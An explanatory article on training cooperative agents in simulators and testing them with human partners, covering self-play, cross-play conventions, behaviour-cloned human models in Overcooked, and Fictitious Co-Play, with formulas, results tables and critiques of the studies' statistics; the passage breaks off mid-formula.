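# How cooperative agents trained in simulated environments perform with human partners

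## Why an agent that works well with itself may fail with a person

Human–AI coordination is the study of software agents that share a task with people. Much of it concerns embodied tasks, in which the agent has a body in a world and must move and handle objects, such as cooking soup in a cramped kitchen, tidying a room, or taking a parcel from someone's hand. Researchers mostly train these agents in a simulator, a program that calculates how each movement affects the bodies and objects in an artificial world. Some simulators are flat grids on which a cook moves one square at a time, while others compute the force of a robot's fingers on a box. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason for this in *A Survey*: a robot can practise in a simulator without the high costs and risks of practising in the real world.

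Cooperative agents take a long time to train. In *When Will You Hand It Over?*, Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to receive a parcel, and the first round of training took 13.1 million time steps, or about five days of nonstop handovers, which no person would sit through. The training partner is therefore normally another program, very often a copy of the agent or a second agent that learns alongside it, and the agent works with a person only later, if at all. An agent trained this way can work fluently with its training partner but be nearly useless with a person.

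### The score of a pair

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. Each agent has a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability based on what the agent has observed. After the agent acts, the simulator returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. When two players share a task, researchers usually give both the same reward. This makes the task a common-payoff game, in which one player can't gain while the other loses, and a mistake by either player lowers the reward for both.

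A single number, the expected return, then measures how well a given pair does. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, define it in a form that comes, with slightly simpler symbols, to this:

S(π, ρ) = E[ ∑ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ], summed over the steps t = 0, 1, …, H

π is the agent's policy and ρ is its partner's. The state sₜ is the whole situation at step t. In the research version of Overcooked, a video game about a shared kitchen, it includes where the cooks stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. The agent's action is aₜ and the partner's is bₜ. R is the reward that both players receive, H is the last step of the round, and E is an average over everything left to chance, such as the starting position and any random choices by the players. Each delivered soup earns both cooks 20 points, so a pair that delivers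 three soups in half of its rounds and five in the other half has an S of 80. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor. With γ a little below 1, an early soup counts for more than a late one.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, so it searches for the policy π that maximises the score S(π, π). The user cares about S(π, h), where h is a person's behaviour, but h plays no part in that search. One common remedy is to train the agent with a partner population, a set of varied simulated partners, and maximise the average of S(π, ρ) over every partner ρ in the set. This helps to the extent that at least one of those partners behaves like the person the agent ends up working with.

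### Mistakes in competition and in cooperation

Programs trained through self-play have beaten the best human players at chess and Go without training against humans. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small game trees to explain why self-play can work in competitive games like these but fail when an agent has to cooperate with a person. In each tree, the agent moves left or right, then the person moves left or right, and the game ends with a numerical score.

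In the competitive game, the number is the agent's payoff and the person wants it small, so the agent values each branch by the lowest payoff the person could leave it with. That payoff is 3 on the right branch and less on the left, so the agent goes right. If the person then picks the wrong reply, the agent gets 7, which is 4 points more than it had planned for.

In the cooperative game, both players receive the same number and want it to be large. To get the best result, 8, the agent must go left and the person must then go right, so the agent goes left. But the person also goes left, and both players get 1, the lowest number in the tree. The agent's plan did not protect against a mistake by the person.

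The agent's best choice depends on how often the person makes mistakes. If the person errs with probability p, the agent's current choice yields 8(1 − p) + 1p, or 8 − 7p, on average. If another branch always yielded 6, it would be the better choice once p rose above 2/7. An agent that has only practised with a flawless partner has had no reason to learn when to switch.

A theorem explains the good outcome in the competitive game. An equilibrium is a set of policies that no player can improve on by changing policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium policy also secures the best possible worst case. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, conclude that if self-play has fully converged in such a game, no human champion can exploit the resulting agent. *Reinforcement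 Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, reports that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games where the players see everything, but may cycle between policies in other games. Even a fully converged agent has no guarantee with strangers in a common-payoff game, because a stranger may be playing a different equilibrium.

Mixed teams of people and agents have done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, which seems to be evidence against the claim that agents that work well with themselves may fail with people. Carroll and colleagues reply that the agents' individual skill may explain those teams' success, with coordination adding little. That is plausible, but the game trees can't be used to test it. Testing it requires a task in which even a very skilled player scores poorly without good coordination, and Carroll and colleagues built their Overcooked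 kitchens in 2019 for that purpose.

### Two good agents that collide

A pair can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Suppose two walkers approach each other in a corridor just wide enough for both, and each keeps to their own left or right. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and the pair scores 1. Otherwise they collide and score 0. Both conventions work equally well, so self-play settles on whichever one the early random moves favoured. If many agents are trained separately, about half will learn to keep left and half to keep right, and each will score 1 with a copy of itself.

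Pairing agents that were trained separately is known as cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, set out the usual bookkeeping, which is to write the score of every pairing into a square table. The average of the diagonal is the self-play score and the average of all other cells is the cross-play score. Four agents from the corridor give this table:

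| | Agent 1 (left) | Agent 2 (left) | Agent 3 (right) | Agent 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 (left) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 4 (right) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1. Off the diagonal, each agent is paired with one agent of its own kind and two of the other kind, so the cross-play score is 1/3. With twenty agents split evenly between the two kinds, the score is 9/19, or 0.47, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of agents grows. Even then, cross-play loses about half the score, although every agent in the table is a competent walker.

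The 0.5 is an average of meetings that each score 1 or 0. In a building where everybody keeps left, one of these agents will score 1 if it happened to learn to keep left in training and 0 if it learned to keep right. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also cluster around several values, so an average over a few training runs can be misleading. Picking a side at random doesn't help, because an agent that does so averages 0.5 with every partner, including a copy of itself. To do better, an agent has to know the local custom or watch the other walker and adjust, and it gets no practice at adjusting when it trains with a copy that always keeps left.

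Keeping left is a convention, an arbitrary but mutually expected way of doing something. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of a cook trained by self-play that relies on receiving onions from its right and may not react sensibly when a person brings them from the left. They also point out that many differences are harmless. For example, two cooks who take different routes to the same pot can swap partners without making fewer soups. Differences matter only if they lower the score when partners change.

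A common-payoff game can be treated as an ordinary decision problem if one planner picks both players' moves. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that this description fails for agents that learn independently. The simplification preserves the best achievable value but leaves out which of several equally good joint moves each player will choose.

Lerer and Peysakhovich created a situation much like the corridor in an experiment. Ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent, and each could see only its own neighbourhood. Across twenty training runs, the agents developed two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent moved into a group of nine that drove on the other side earned less than it had in its original group. The researchers then added twenty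 recorded moves from the destination group to the agent's training, as examples to imitate. These were far too few to teach driving by imitation alone, but they were enough to put the agent on the correct side of the road, which suggests that the moved agents had lacked a little information rather than skill.

In other games, the policy that does best with a copy of itself does close to the worst with a stranger. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game with ten levers in which two players score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play always picks one of the nine and scores 1 with its copy. With an independently trained partner, it has a one in nine chance of matching, so its expected score is 0.11. Two players who planned for an unfamiliar partner would both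 pull the tenth lever and score 0.9. The researchers also tested agents on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25 in which players give each other hints. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.97 with copies of themselves (self-play) and 2.52 with agents from other training runs (cross-play). An agent from one run used a certain colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, but an agent from another run took that hint as an instruction to play the second.

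*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) observes that a fall in score shows that a convention existed but not what it was. In an embodied task, the convention can be one that nobody would think to look for. Khoshnazar and colleagues' parcel receiver completed 95% of handovers with the giver it had trained with, but only 30.5% with scripted givers it had not trained with. The researchers then changed one property of the familiar giver at a time. Removing its fine corrections of position made almost no difference. Making it start one second late cut success from 95% to 6%, and from 87% to 34% in a second training run. Because giver and receiver shared a reward, the giver lost points by waiting, so it always began at once. The receiver had learned to grasp where the parcel would be after an immediate start.

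Cross-play would hardly have exposed this. The two receivers still succeeded 96% and 79.5% of the time when each was paired with the giver from the other training run, because both givers had learned the same timing. Further training with a random hidden delay of up to one second before the giver started raised success with the scripted givers to about 80%. No people took part, so it is unknown how well the scripted givers cover the range of human timing.

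### Strangers, recorded people and real people

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner without having practiced together. In the strict sense used by Hu and colleagues, several designers agree on a training method and nothing else, and their trained agents must then cooperate. A person does not fit this definition, because nobody trained them by the agreed method and they bring habits from real kitchens and roads. Experiments with people use the term more loosely, for a person and an agent who have not met before. Whether cross-play scores predict how well such pairs cooperate has to be tested.

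Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often test agents with a human proxy, a model that stands in for a person. They usually make the proxy by behaviour cloning, which means recording people playing and training a model, by supervised learning, to output the action the person took in each recorded situation. Carroll and colleagues cloned one model for the agent to train with and another, from separate recordings, to test it with, so that the agent could not learn the test model's quirks during training.

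A proxy is unreliable in situations that the recordings do not cover. Carroll and colleagues' proxies sometimes walked into each other repeatedly until an added rule made them take a random step. A proxy also does not learn while it plays. A person who has twice bumped into an agent that does not give way will probably step aside the third time, but a proxy will not, so the agent can look worse in simulation than it is in use. The direct check is human-in-the-loop evaluation, in which a real person controls one of the bodies in the simulator.

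### Three changes that go by the name of transfer

Researchers who report that a cooperative agent "transfers" may mean that it works with people after training with programs, that it works in rooms that were not in its training, or that it works on a physical robot. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

Most of the evidence concerns replacing simulated partners with people inside the same simulator. In Overcooked, the kitchen stays the same and a person at a keyboard controls one of the cooks. Studies without human participants have also mostly varied the partner. Zhang and colleagues count more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, almost all of them about new partners in a familiar kitchen.

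New surroundings are a separate difficulty. Zhang and colleagues isolated it in a very simple task, in which two agents on a grid had to go to the same goal, out of two, and stay there. Agents trained with the goals in fixed places failed when the goals moved, even if they had trained with a varied population of partners. An agent trained by self-play on many goal positions handled new positions well but lost points with a new partner. When both the partner and the positions were new, it earned about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions.

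An agent moved from the simulator to a physical robot gets a different body. Khoshnazar and colleagues' receiver got the exact positions of the hand and parcel from the simulator and used no camera. A real robot has to estimate those positions from its sensors, and its motors and grip will never quite match the simulated ones. The task also changes for the person. In Overcooked, a human player has the same six actions as the agent, carries no weight and cannot get hurt in a collision, so a good score doesn't show how well the two would work together in a real kitchen.

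## Overcooked, 2019: training with a model of human play

Self-play leaves people out of training. To address this, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing a version of Overcooked together, trained a model to imitate their play, and then trained an agent with that model as its partner. They compared this agent with others that had trained only with programs like themselves, first in simulation and then with 60 people.

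Researchers in human–robot interaction had already stopped assuming that people act optimally, and a reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked what Carroll and colleagues' paper added to their work. One thing it added was a test of the idea on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The paper also provided an environment that anyone could use. Zhang and colleagues still tested their agents in the same five kitchens in 2026, with cloned proxies as well as people.

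### Five kitchens

Carroll and colleagues reduced the 2016 video game Overcooked to a small grid on which the only objects are onions, dishes and soups. At each time step, each cook chooses one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the square in front of them. The effect of interacting depends on the square; for example, a cook holding an onion and facing a pot drops the onion in. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, leave them to cook for 20 time steps, and tip the soup into a dish. Carrying it to the serving area earns 20 points. A test round lasts 400 time steps.

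Each soup takes several trips, so the cooks have to divide the work while keeping out of each other's way in tight kitchens. Every layout tests some part of this coordination.

| Layout | The kitchen | What the cooks have to manage |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small shared room | Moving around without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | One cook is better placed to fill the two pots, the other to deliver soup | Choosing the jobs that suit each side |
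| Coordination Ring | A single loop of free squares | Travelling between opposite corners without blocking the loop |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can serve a soup alone | Agreeing on a joint plan; collisions are not an issue |
| Counter Circuit | A loop around a central counter | Noticing that it is quicker to pass onions over the counter than to carry them round |

Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure in Asymmetric Advantages. The person stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. The person's side is better for fetching onions and the agent's for deliveries, so the best plan is for the person to add the onion and the agent to serve the soup. But the person looks set to pick up a dish. An agent that assumes its partner is optimal predicts that the person will turn round for an onion, so it keeps walking towards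 its own dishes. Both cooks then try to serve the same soup, and nobody fills the other pot.

The score measures how much soup a pair makes, which only partly reflects how well the two cooperate. In every layout except Forced Coordination, one cook can earn points alone. *Who is Helping Whom?*, a 2025 study from Arizona State University, measured how much each Overcooked player relied on the other's actions and found that high-scoring teams often relied on each other very little.

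### A partner made from recordings

The discussion under *human ai collaboration*, a post about the experiment by its co-author Rohin Shah, contains a short argument against preparing an agent for every conceivable partner instead of having it learn about people. Two people who have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails", without conferring will probably manage it, but nobody can reliably match a partner who might follow any rule. The wider the range of partners an agent has to allow for, the less it can rely on shared customs.

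Carroll and colleagues recruited pairs of people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and recorded games of about 1,200 time steps. They threw out games that ended early or scored less than roughly what one person could earn alone, which was 220 points in Cramped Room. The clones therefore learned from a small sample of fairly competent pairs, with 17 games for Asymmetric Advantages, 12 for Forced Coordination, 15 for Counter Circuit and 16 for each of the other two layouts.

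The researchers randomly divided each layout's games into two groups, one for the training clone and one for the test proxy, and split every game into two records, one for each player. With so little data, a network working from the raw grid would have generalised poorly, so the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-chosen features, such as the relative positions of the nearest onion, the nearest dish and the other cook. The clones used these features to assign a probability to each of the six actions. The rule that stopped clones from endlessly walking into each other took effect when a clone had been in the same place for three time steps.

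The researchers trained five clones for each group and picked one from each by hand. They chose a proxy that scored slightly higher than the training clone, reasoning that a copy usually plays a little worse than the person it copies.

### Training with the clone

Once the partner is a fixed model, the two-player game becomes an ordinary one-player problem. Let c(b | s) be the probability that the clone takes action b in state s, and let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the kitchen moves to state s′ when the agent does a and its partner does b. The agent then faces a kitchen with these dynamics:

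P_c(s′ | s, a) = ∑ c(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b), summed over the partner's actions b

If the clone steps out of a doorway 70% of the time, the agent is in a kitchen where that doorway clears with probability 0.7. The formula doesn't require the clone to be good at the game, and the agent learns which actions earn reward with a partner that behaves this way. Carroll and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Early in training they added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in a pot, and gradually reduced them to zero.

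Training with the clone from the start went badly in most kitchens. A beginner paired with a competent partner earns points even if it does nothing, and many agents never learned to do more. The researchers therefore began with self-play and phased in the clone. In Cramped Room, the agent's partner was a copy of itself for the first 500,000 time steps. The share of self-play then fell linearly to zero at 3 million steps, and the agent trained only with the clone after that. Forced Coordination needed no schedule, because an idle agent there earns nothing.

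### The agents it had to beat

The comparison included an agent trained by pure self-play with the same algorithm and one from population-based training, in which three agents trained in every possible pairing. After each round, the procedure replaced the weakest agent with a copy of the strongest and randomly altered some of the copy's training settings, such as how fast it learned. Because the three agents learned together, they could settle on shared conventions, so having several partners did not necessarily prepare them for a stranger. Later methods that don't use human data train with larger and more deliberately varied populations.

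The clone itself was the third agent tested. It plays roughly as a person would but does not try to make the best use of its partner. Including it therefore helps separate the benefit of acting like a person from the benefit of having practised with one.

Carroll and colleagues also wrote planners, which search for good moves instead of learning them. One planner worked out a near-optimal plan for both cooks, took the first step, and then planned again based on what its partner had done. Another received a model of its partner and planned around it. The search took so much computation that the researchers could run it in only two of the five kitchens.

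Finally, the researchers trained what they called the gold standard, an agent whose training partner was the test proxy itself. An agent would not have this advantage with a real stranger, but the gold standard's score is a rough estimate of the most soup any partner could make with that proxy.

### Results with the simulated person

Self-play and population-based agents scored very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the proxy, where they struggled to match even the imitation agent. The agent trained with the clone usually did better than all of them and came closer to the gold standard.

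Part of the drop was unavoidable, because the proxy plays less well than a trained agent. The gold standard makes it possible to separate this part from the rest. If π is the self-play agent, q is the proxy and π_q is the agent trained with q, then

S(π, π) − S(π, q) = [S(π, π) − S(π_q, q)] + [S(π_q, q) − S(π, q)]

The first bracket is roughly how much the score drops because the partner is weaker. The second is how much it drops because the self-play agent has not learned to work with that partner, and Carroll and colleagues found that this drop was large. The division is only approximate, since reinforcement learning does not always find the best policy. In one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, a trained agent and a proxy outscored two trained agents, probably because the proxy's job was hard to learn by trial and error.

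The planners gave a similar result but were more sensitive to errors in their model of the partner. The joint planner did better with itself than any agent trained by self-play, but its score collapsed with the proxy, largely because it planned for a partner that moved with perfect efficiency. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one that used the training clone as its model of the proxy often did terribly. The researchers had made all of these players deterministic to keep the search manageable, so even a slightly wrong model could leave a pair repeating the same moves until time ran out. The reinforcement-learning agent used an equally imperfect model and still benefited, perhaps because its training partner acted with some randomness.

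### Results with 60 people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one type of agent: self-play, population-based or clone-trained. Teams with the clone-trained agent scored highest in three layouts and about as high as the best of the other teams in the remaining two. In some layouts, they also made significantly more soup than teams of two people.

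An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, gave F(2,224) = 6.49 for the type of agent. If the type of agent made no difference, a value that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand studies. In follow-up tests, the clone-trained agent did better than agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and by population-based training (p < .01). The analysis used individual games as its data points, but each person played up to five, and games by the same person tend to be similar. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than these figures suggest.

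The result also depends on which games are included. The researchers removed 41 games after inspecting them by hand, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with each of the other two. In some, the person did nothing or the recording was too short. In many others, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see what would break it. When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, F(2, 250) fell to 4.10. The paper reports this as p < .01, but the correct value is about .018. The lead over population-based training remained significant, while the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06).

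One reviewer pointed out that the error bars were clearly apart in only two layouts. Another asked whether everyone had played the layouts in the same order, and they had. The fixed order does not bias the comparison between agents within a layout, but it makes differences between layouts hard to interpret, because people had already practiced with their partner for four rounds by the time they reached the last one. The study is decent evidence that training with a model cloned from human play helps on average, but weak evidence about which layouts it helps in.

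### Stubborn agents and flexible people

A rigid convention also caused problems in the games with people. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, but people used both. The agent would wait for someone to deliver the soup from the top pot while the person was filling the bottom one. The clone-trained agent had practised with a partner that used both pots, and it switched between them.

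In Coordination Ring, self-play and population-based agents played as if traffic went one way round the loop for each part of the job. People have no fixed direction, so they met the agent head-on, and the agent kept pushing until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent was more flexible. When it carried onions, it tended to take whichever route the person had left free, but when it held a dish and a soup was ready, it took the shortest path even if someone was standing there.

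This kind of blocking continued with later agents. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), volunteers who played Coordination Ring with four newer agents said blocking annoyed them most. Only one of the four could make way for a person, and the other three could not free themselves once they were stuck.

Carroll and colleagues noticed that in Cramped Room, the self-play agents always went right and then down after picking up a soup, even when a person in the top right corner was blocking the way and going down first would have worked just as well. People learned within a round to keep the corner clear, but the proxy never did.

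The clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than in simulation. The researchers' main explanation is that people learn to work around a stubborn partner, which helps the stubborn partner's score most. The clone-trained agent gained less because people had less to work around. It had also never trained with a partner that learned, so it had no practice at taking advantage of one.

The explanation is plausible, but the user study did not test it directly. Later experiments support parts of it. For *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) rebuilt Cramped Room and had 23 people each play 20 rounds with the same self-play agent. The agent delivered about 7.5 soups a round with a copy of itself and far fewer with people. People made a growing share of the deliveries over the 20 rounds, so they were changing how they played, but the team's score stayed flat. Pairs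 of people improved steadily over the same number of rounds. McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that the agent could do most of the work alone, which would hide whatever its partner learned.

In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that scores rose with practice among 80 players. But the players met different agents in random order, and about half of the players were new to Overcooked, so much of the gain may have come from learning the game rather than learning a partner. The researchers also note that a person can raise a bad team's score by doing the job alone, so they counted soups and also asked players to rate each agent.

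Adaptation was probably not the only reason for the smaller lead. The training clone and the proxy came from the same method and the same pool of players, so the clone resembled the proxy more closely than it resembled a new person. This raises a clone-trained agent's score in simulation, and for that reason Liang and colleagues declined to rank such agents by their scores with a proxy. Speed may have mattered too. In the 2023 study, the agents paused for seven steps before each move because earlier testers had found that a much faster agent left them little to do. Carroll and colleagues did not slow their agents down. They also improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the simulation and user-study results come from slightly different agents.

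### Where the clone was a poor likeness

Carroll and colleagues tested how well each trained policy predicted a person's next action. They scored each prediction by −ln p, where p is the probability the policy gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. A blind guess among six actions scores ln 6, or about 1.8. The clones predicted people's actions much better than the self-play and population-based policies did. Those policies so often gave the person's action a probability near zero that the researchers had to stop p from falling below 0.001, which capped the score at about 6.9.

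In Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, most pairs of clones scored about as much as an average pair of people. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they scored much less, so the agent had learned to work with a partner that didn't play like a person. If a clone seldom passes onions over the counter, for example, the agent has no reason to learn to wait for them. Carroll and colleagues attribute the agent's weaker results with people in those two kitchens to this mismatch.

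Training with a good clone did not guarantee a good agent either. In one starting position in Asymmetric Advantages, reinforcement learning got stuck on a policy that left most of the hard work to the clone, even though training had begun with self-play to prevent this. The agent also left the hard work to human partners.

The 2023 study compared recorded games by the fraction of onions and deliveries each player handled. People ranged from those who did nearly all the cooking to those who did nearly all the delivering, and the clones covered only part of that range. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that clones trained on the small human dataset stand on one spot most of the time. To deal with this, Carroll and colleagues made stuck clones move at random, while another team removed the option of standing still. Scores "with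 the human proxy" may therefore not be comparable across papers.

Agents trained with these clones can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *OvercookedV2*, a 2025 study of the benchmark, reports that the agents Carroll and colleagues had put online, including the clone-trained ones, often stopped making progress when a human player left plates on several counters in Cramped Room. They stood in a corner or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down. They had the skills to make another soup, but they had not trained in a kitchen that looked like this. This fits another explanation of the 2019 results, that the clone helped only by leading the agent into a wider range of situations. Carroll and colleagues considered that explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

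Even so, the method has worked reasonably well with new players. Liang and colleagues trained an agent with a clone for a harder version of Counter Circuit, in which players can make onion or tomato soup and the wrong ingredient can ruin a pot. The agent averaged 85 points a game with people, more than any of the three existing methods they tested that used no human data. In the ordinary Counter Circuit, it averaged 54, compared with 76 for the best of those methods. Some players still found the agent hard to work with, and one complained that it "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed".

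Carroll and colleagues suggested several ways to improve the human model. One was to collect new games between people and the latest agent and retrain the clone on them. Another was to train the agent with many rough human models at once. None of these models would have to be accurate, as long as together they covered the ways people play. It may also be possible to predict people without copying them so directly. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), a model that adjusts to a player's consistent mistakes predicted people in Overcooked nearly as well as a clone did.

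## Fictitious Co-Play: varied partners in place of human data

Training an agent with a cloned human requires recordings of people, and a clone made from a few games captures only some of the ways people play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained an agent for the Overcooked kitchens using only programs as its partners. They then tested it with 114 people. Teams with this agent made more soup than teams with a clone-trained agent, and people slightly preferred it.

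The method is called Fictitious Co-Play, after fictitious self-play, a technique for competitive games in which agents also train against past versions of themselves.

### Building the population

In the first stage, the researchers train 32 agents separately by self-play. The agents use the same algorithm and the same kind of network, and differ only in the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights. As in the corridor, this difference is enough for the agents to settle on different conventions, such as circling a counter in opposite directions or favouring different pots.

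Each run lasts a billion time steps, and the program saves a copy of the agent, called a checkpoint, every ten million steps. The researchers keep three checkpoints from each run: the untrained network from the start, the expert from the end, and the one whose score came closest to half of the expert's. An untrained network acts more or less at random, so the three copies represent a useless partner, a mediocre one and a good one. The 32 training runs therefore produce 96 partners, and the weaker ones need no extra training.

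In the second stage, the researchers freeze all 96 partners, so that they no longer learn, and train one new agent with them. The training procedure draws a partner at random for each round. With S(π, ρ) again standing for the expected return of a pair, the new agent's policy π should maximise

F(π) = (1/96) ∑ S(π, ρᵢₖ), summed over the seeds i = 1, …, 32 and the checkpoints k = 1, 2, 3

The agent is not told which partner it is playing with, but its network has a memory, so its next action can depend on what the partner has done so far in the round.

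The corridor also shows why freezing the partners matters. Suppose the same two walkers meet ten times and score 1 each time they pass. If both are still learning, they can get all ten points by settling on the left, and the agent learns only to keep left. Now suppose the partner is frozen and is equally likely to always keep left or always keep right. An agent that always keeps left averages 5 points, while one that guesses at the first meeting and then copies its partner's side averages 9.5. A frozen partner never adapts to the agent, so to score well the agent has to notice the partner's habits and adjust.

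Fictitious Co-Play needs no recordings of human play, but it takes a lot of computation. It requires 33 training runs of a billion steps each. At five steps a second, the speed at which people later played, one run would take more than six years of continuous play.

### What the checkpoints contribute

Before involving people, Strouse and colleagues tested the agent with three kinds of partner it had not trained with: a human proxy, a varied set of 60 self-play agents, and the untrained networks from that set. They also trained versions of the agent with populations that left out the checkpoints, varied the size and memory of the partners' networks, or did both. The table gives the average number of soups per round of 540 time steps, across all five layouts.

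| Partners in training differed in | With the human proxy | With varied self-play agents | With untrained partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and checkpoint (the full method) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Seed only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Seed, checkpoint and network | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Seed and network | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Without the checkpoints, the agent made less than half as much soup with the proxy and almost none with an untrained partner. The results in the last column are biased towards the full method, which had trained with partners of exactly that kind, but the proxy results don't have this bias. Training with 32 experts that had formed their conventions independently was not enough to prepare the agent for the proxy. Even a population of just four seeds, with three checkpoints each, led to 8.4 soups with the proxy. The score rose to 10.6 with 32 seeds but only to 10.8 with 128.

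In these kitchens, training with partners of different skill helped more than training with partners who followed extra conventions, probably because people are slow. In the later games, human players stood still for most time steps, which expert self-play agents seldom do. An agent trained only with experts has had no practice with a partner who stands in the way or leaves a job undone.

The agent may have achieved these scores without much cooperation. An untrained partner contributes very little, so 8.6 soups is roughly what the agent can make on its own while its partner moves erratically around the kitchen. With the proxy, it made only two more. Training with so many weak partners may mostly teach an agent to do the work itself and keep out of its partner's way.

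### The study with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for research studies. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds, four in each kitchen, with a different agent in each of a kitchen's four rounds. After every second round, they rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred. They earned a bonus of ten cents per soup, which averaged $6.74 per person, or a little over three soups a round. Unlike in the 2019 study, everyone played with every type of agent, so differences in skill between people affected the comparison much less.

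The study compared the Fictitious Co-Play agent with three main alternatives: a self-play agent, an agent trained with a model that imitated human play, and an agent from a population of 32 trained together. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup on average across the kitchens than teams with any of the others (p < .001 for each comparison), and at least as much in each individual kitchen. The version without checkpoints again did far worse than the full method.

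The preference results also favor the new agent but are weaker. People clearly preferred it to the self-play agent, but its lead over the jointly trained agent was smaller (p = .011), and its lead over the clone-trained agent only just reached significance (p = .047). The paper calls this a "strong subjective preference", but a p-value of .047 would not remain significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, people sometimes preferred another agent. Among the other agents, people preferred the clone-trained agent to the jointly trained one (p = .003), although teams with either delivered about the same amount of soup.

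Recordings of the games suggest that the Fictitious Co-Play agent's teams made more soup because the agent moved more and used both pots. It moved in 35% of time steps, and it moved more than any other agent in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, so it probably spent less time stuck behind people. One participant wrote that some partners got "'stuck' until I moved out of their way". The agent also used the two pots about equally, as people did, while all the other agents strongly favoured one.

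### How good was the clone-trained rival?

Strouse and colleagues had about a third as much human data as Carroll and colleagues had used in 2019. They recorded five games per layout, compared with about sixteen. Their paper gives the difference as 12,000 time steps per layout against 18,000, but only the first figure appears to count the two players' steps separately. Counted the same way, the figures are 12,000 and 36,000. They used half of their recordings for the test proxy, which left the training clone with the equivalent of two and a half games per layout.

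The smaller dataset weakens the comparison but probably doesn't invalidate it. The clone-trained agent still clearly outperformed self-play when paired with people, so even a clone built from so little data was useful. In simulation, the Fictitious Co-Play agent also outscored the clone-trained agent when paired with the proxy, a test that tends to favor clone-trained agents. Strouse and colleagues also noticed no loss of performance from the smaller dataset.

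The agents' use of the pots suggests otherwise. The 2019 clone-trained agent switched between both pots, while the 2021 version mostly used one. Limited data could explain this difference, but so could other changes. The 2021 agents saw only a seven-by-seven window of the kitchen around themselves, and a single network had to play all five layouts, whereas Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each.

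Later evidence is mixed. Liang and colleagues tested a clone-trained agent in two versions of Counter Circuit, and it beat the existing methods without human data in only one. The 2021 result is good evidence that training with varied partners can work better than training with a clone made from a handful of games, which may be all that many projects can collect. Whether it works better than training with a good clone is still open. The two approaches can also be combined, as Strouse and colleagues suggest.

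### Partners with tastes of their own

A more basic objection is that all 96 partners were trained for the same reward, 20 points per delivery. They make soup in different ways and with different skill, but people may care about something other than that reward. Strouse and colleagues acknowledged that their method could produce poor partners when a task's reward doesn't accurately describe how people approach it.

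*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a test of Fictitious Co-Play in a kitchen called Distant Tomato, where players can make soup from three onions or from three tomatoes, but the tomatoes take longer to fetch. Every partner in the population learned to make only onion soup, and so did the final agent. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, this agent drops onions into the pot, and the mixed soup is worthless. Adding more seeds is unlikely to help, because the official reward favours onions whatever the starting weights.

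The researchers' answer was to give some of the training partners a private reward of the form

R_w = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_mφ_m

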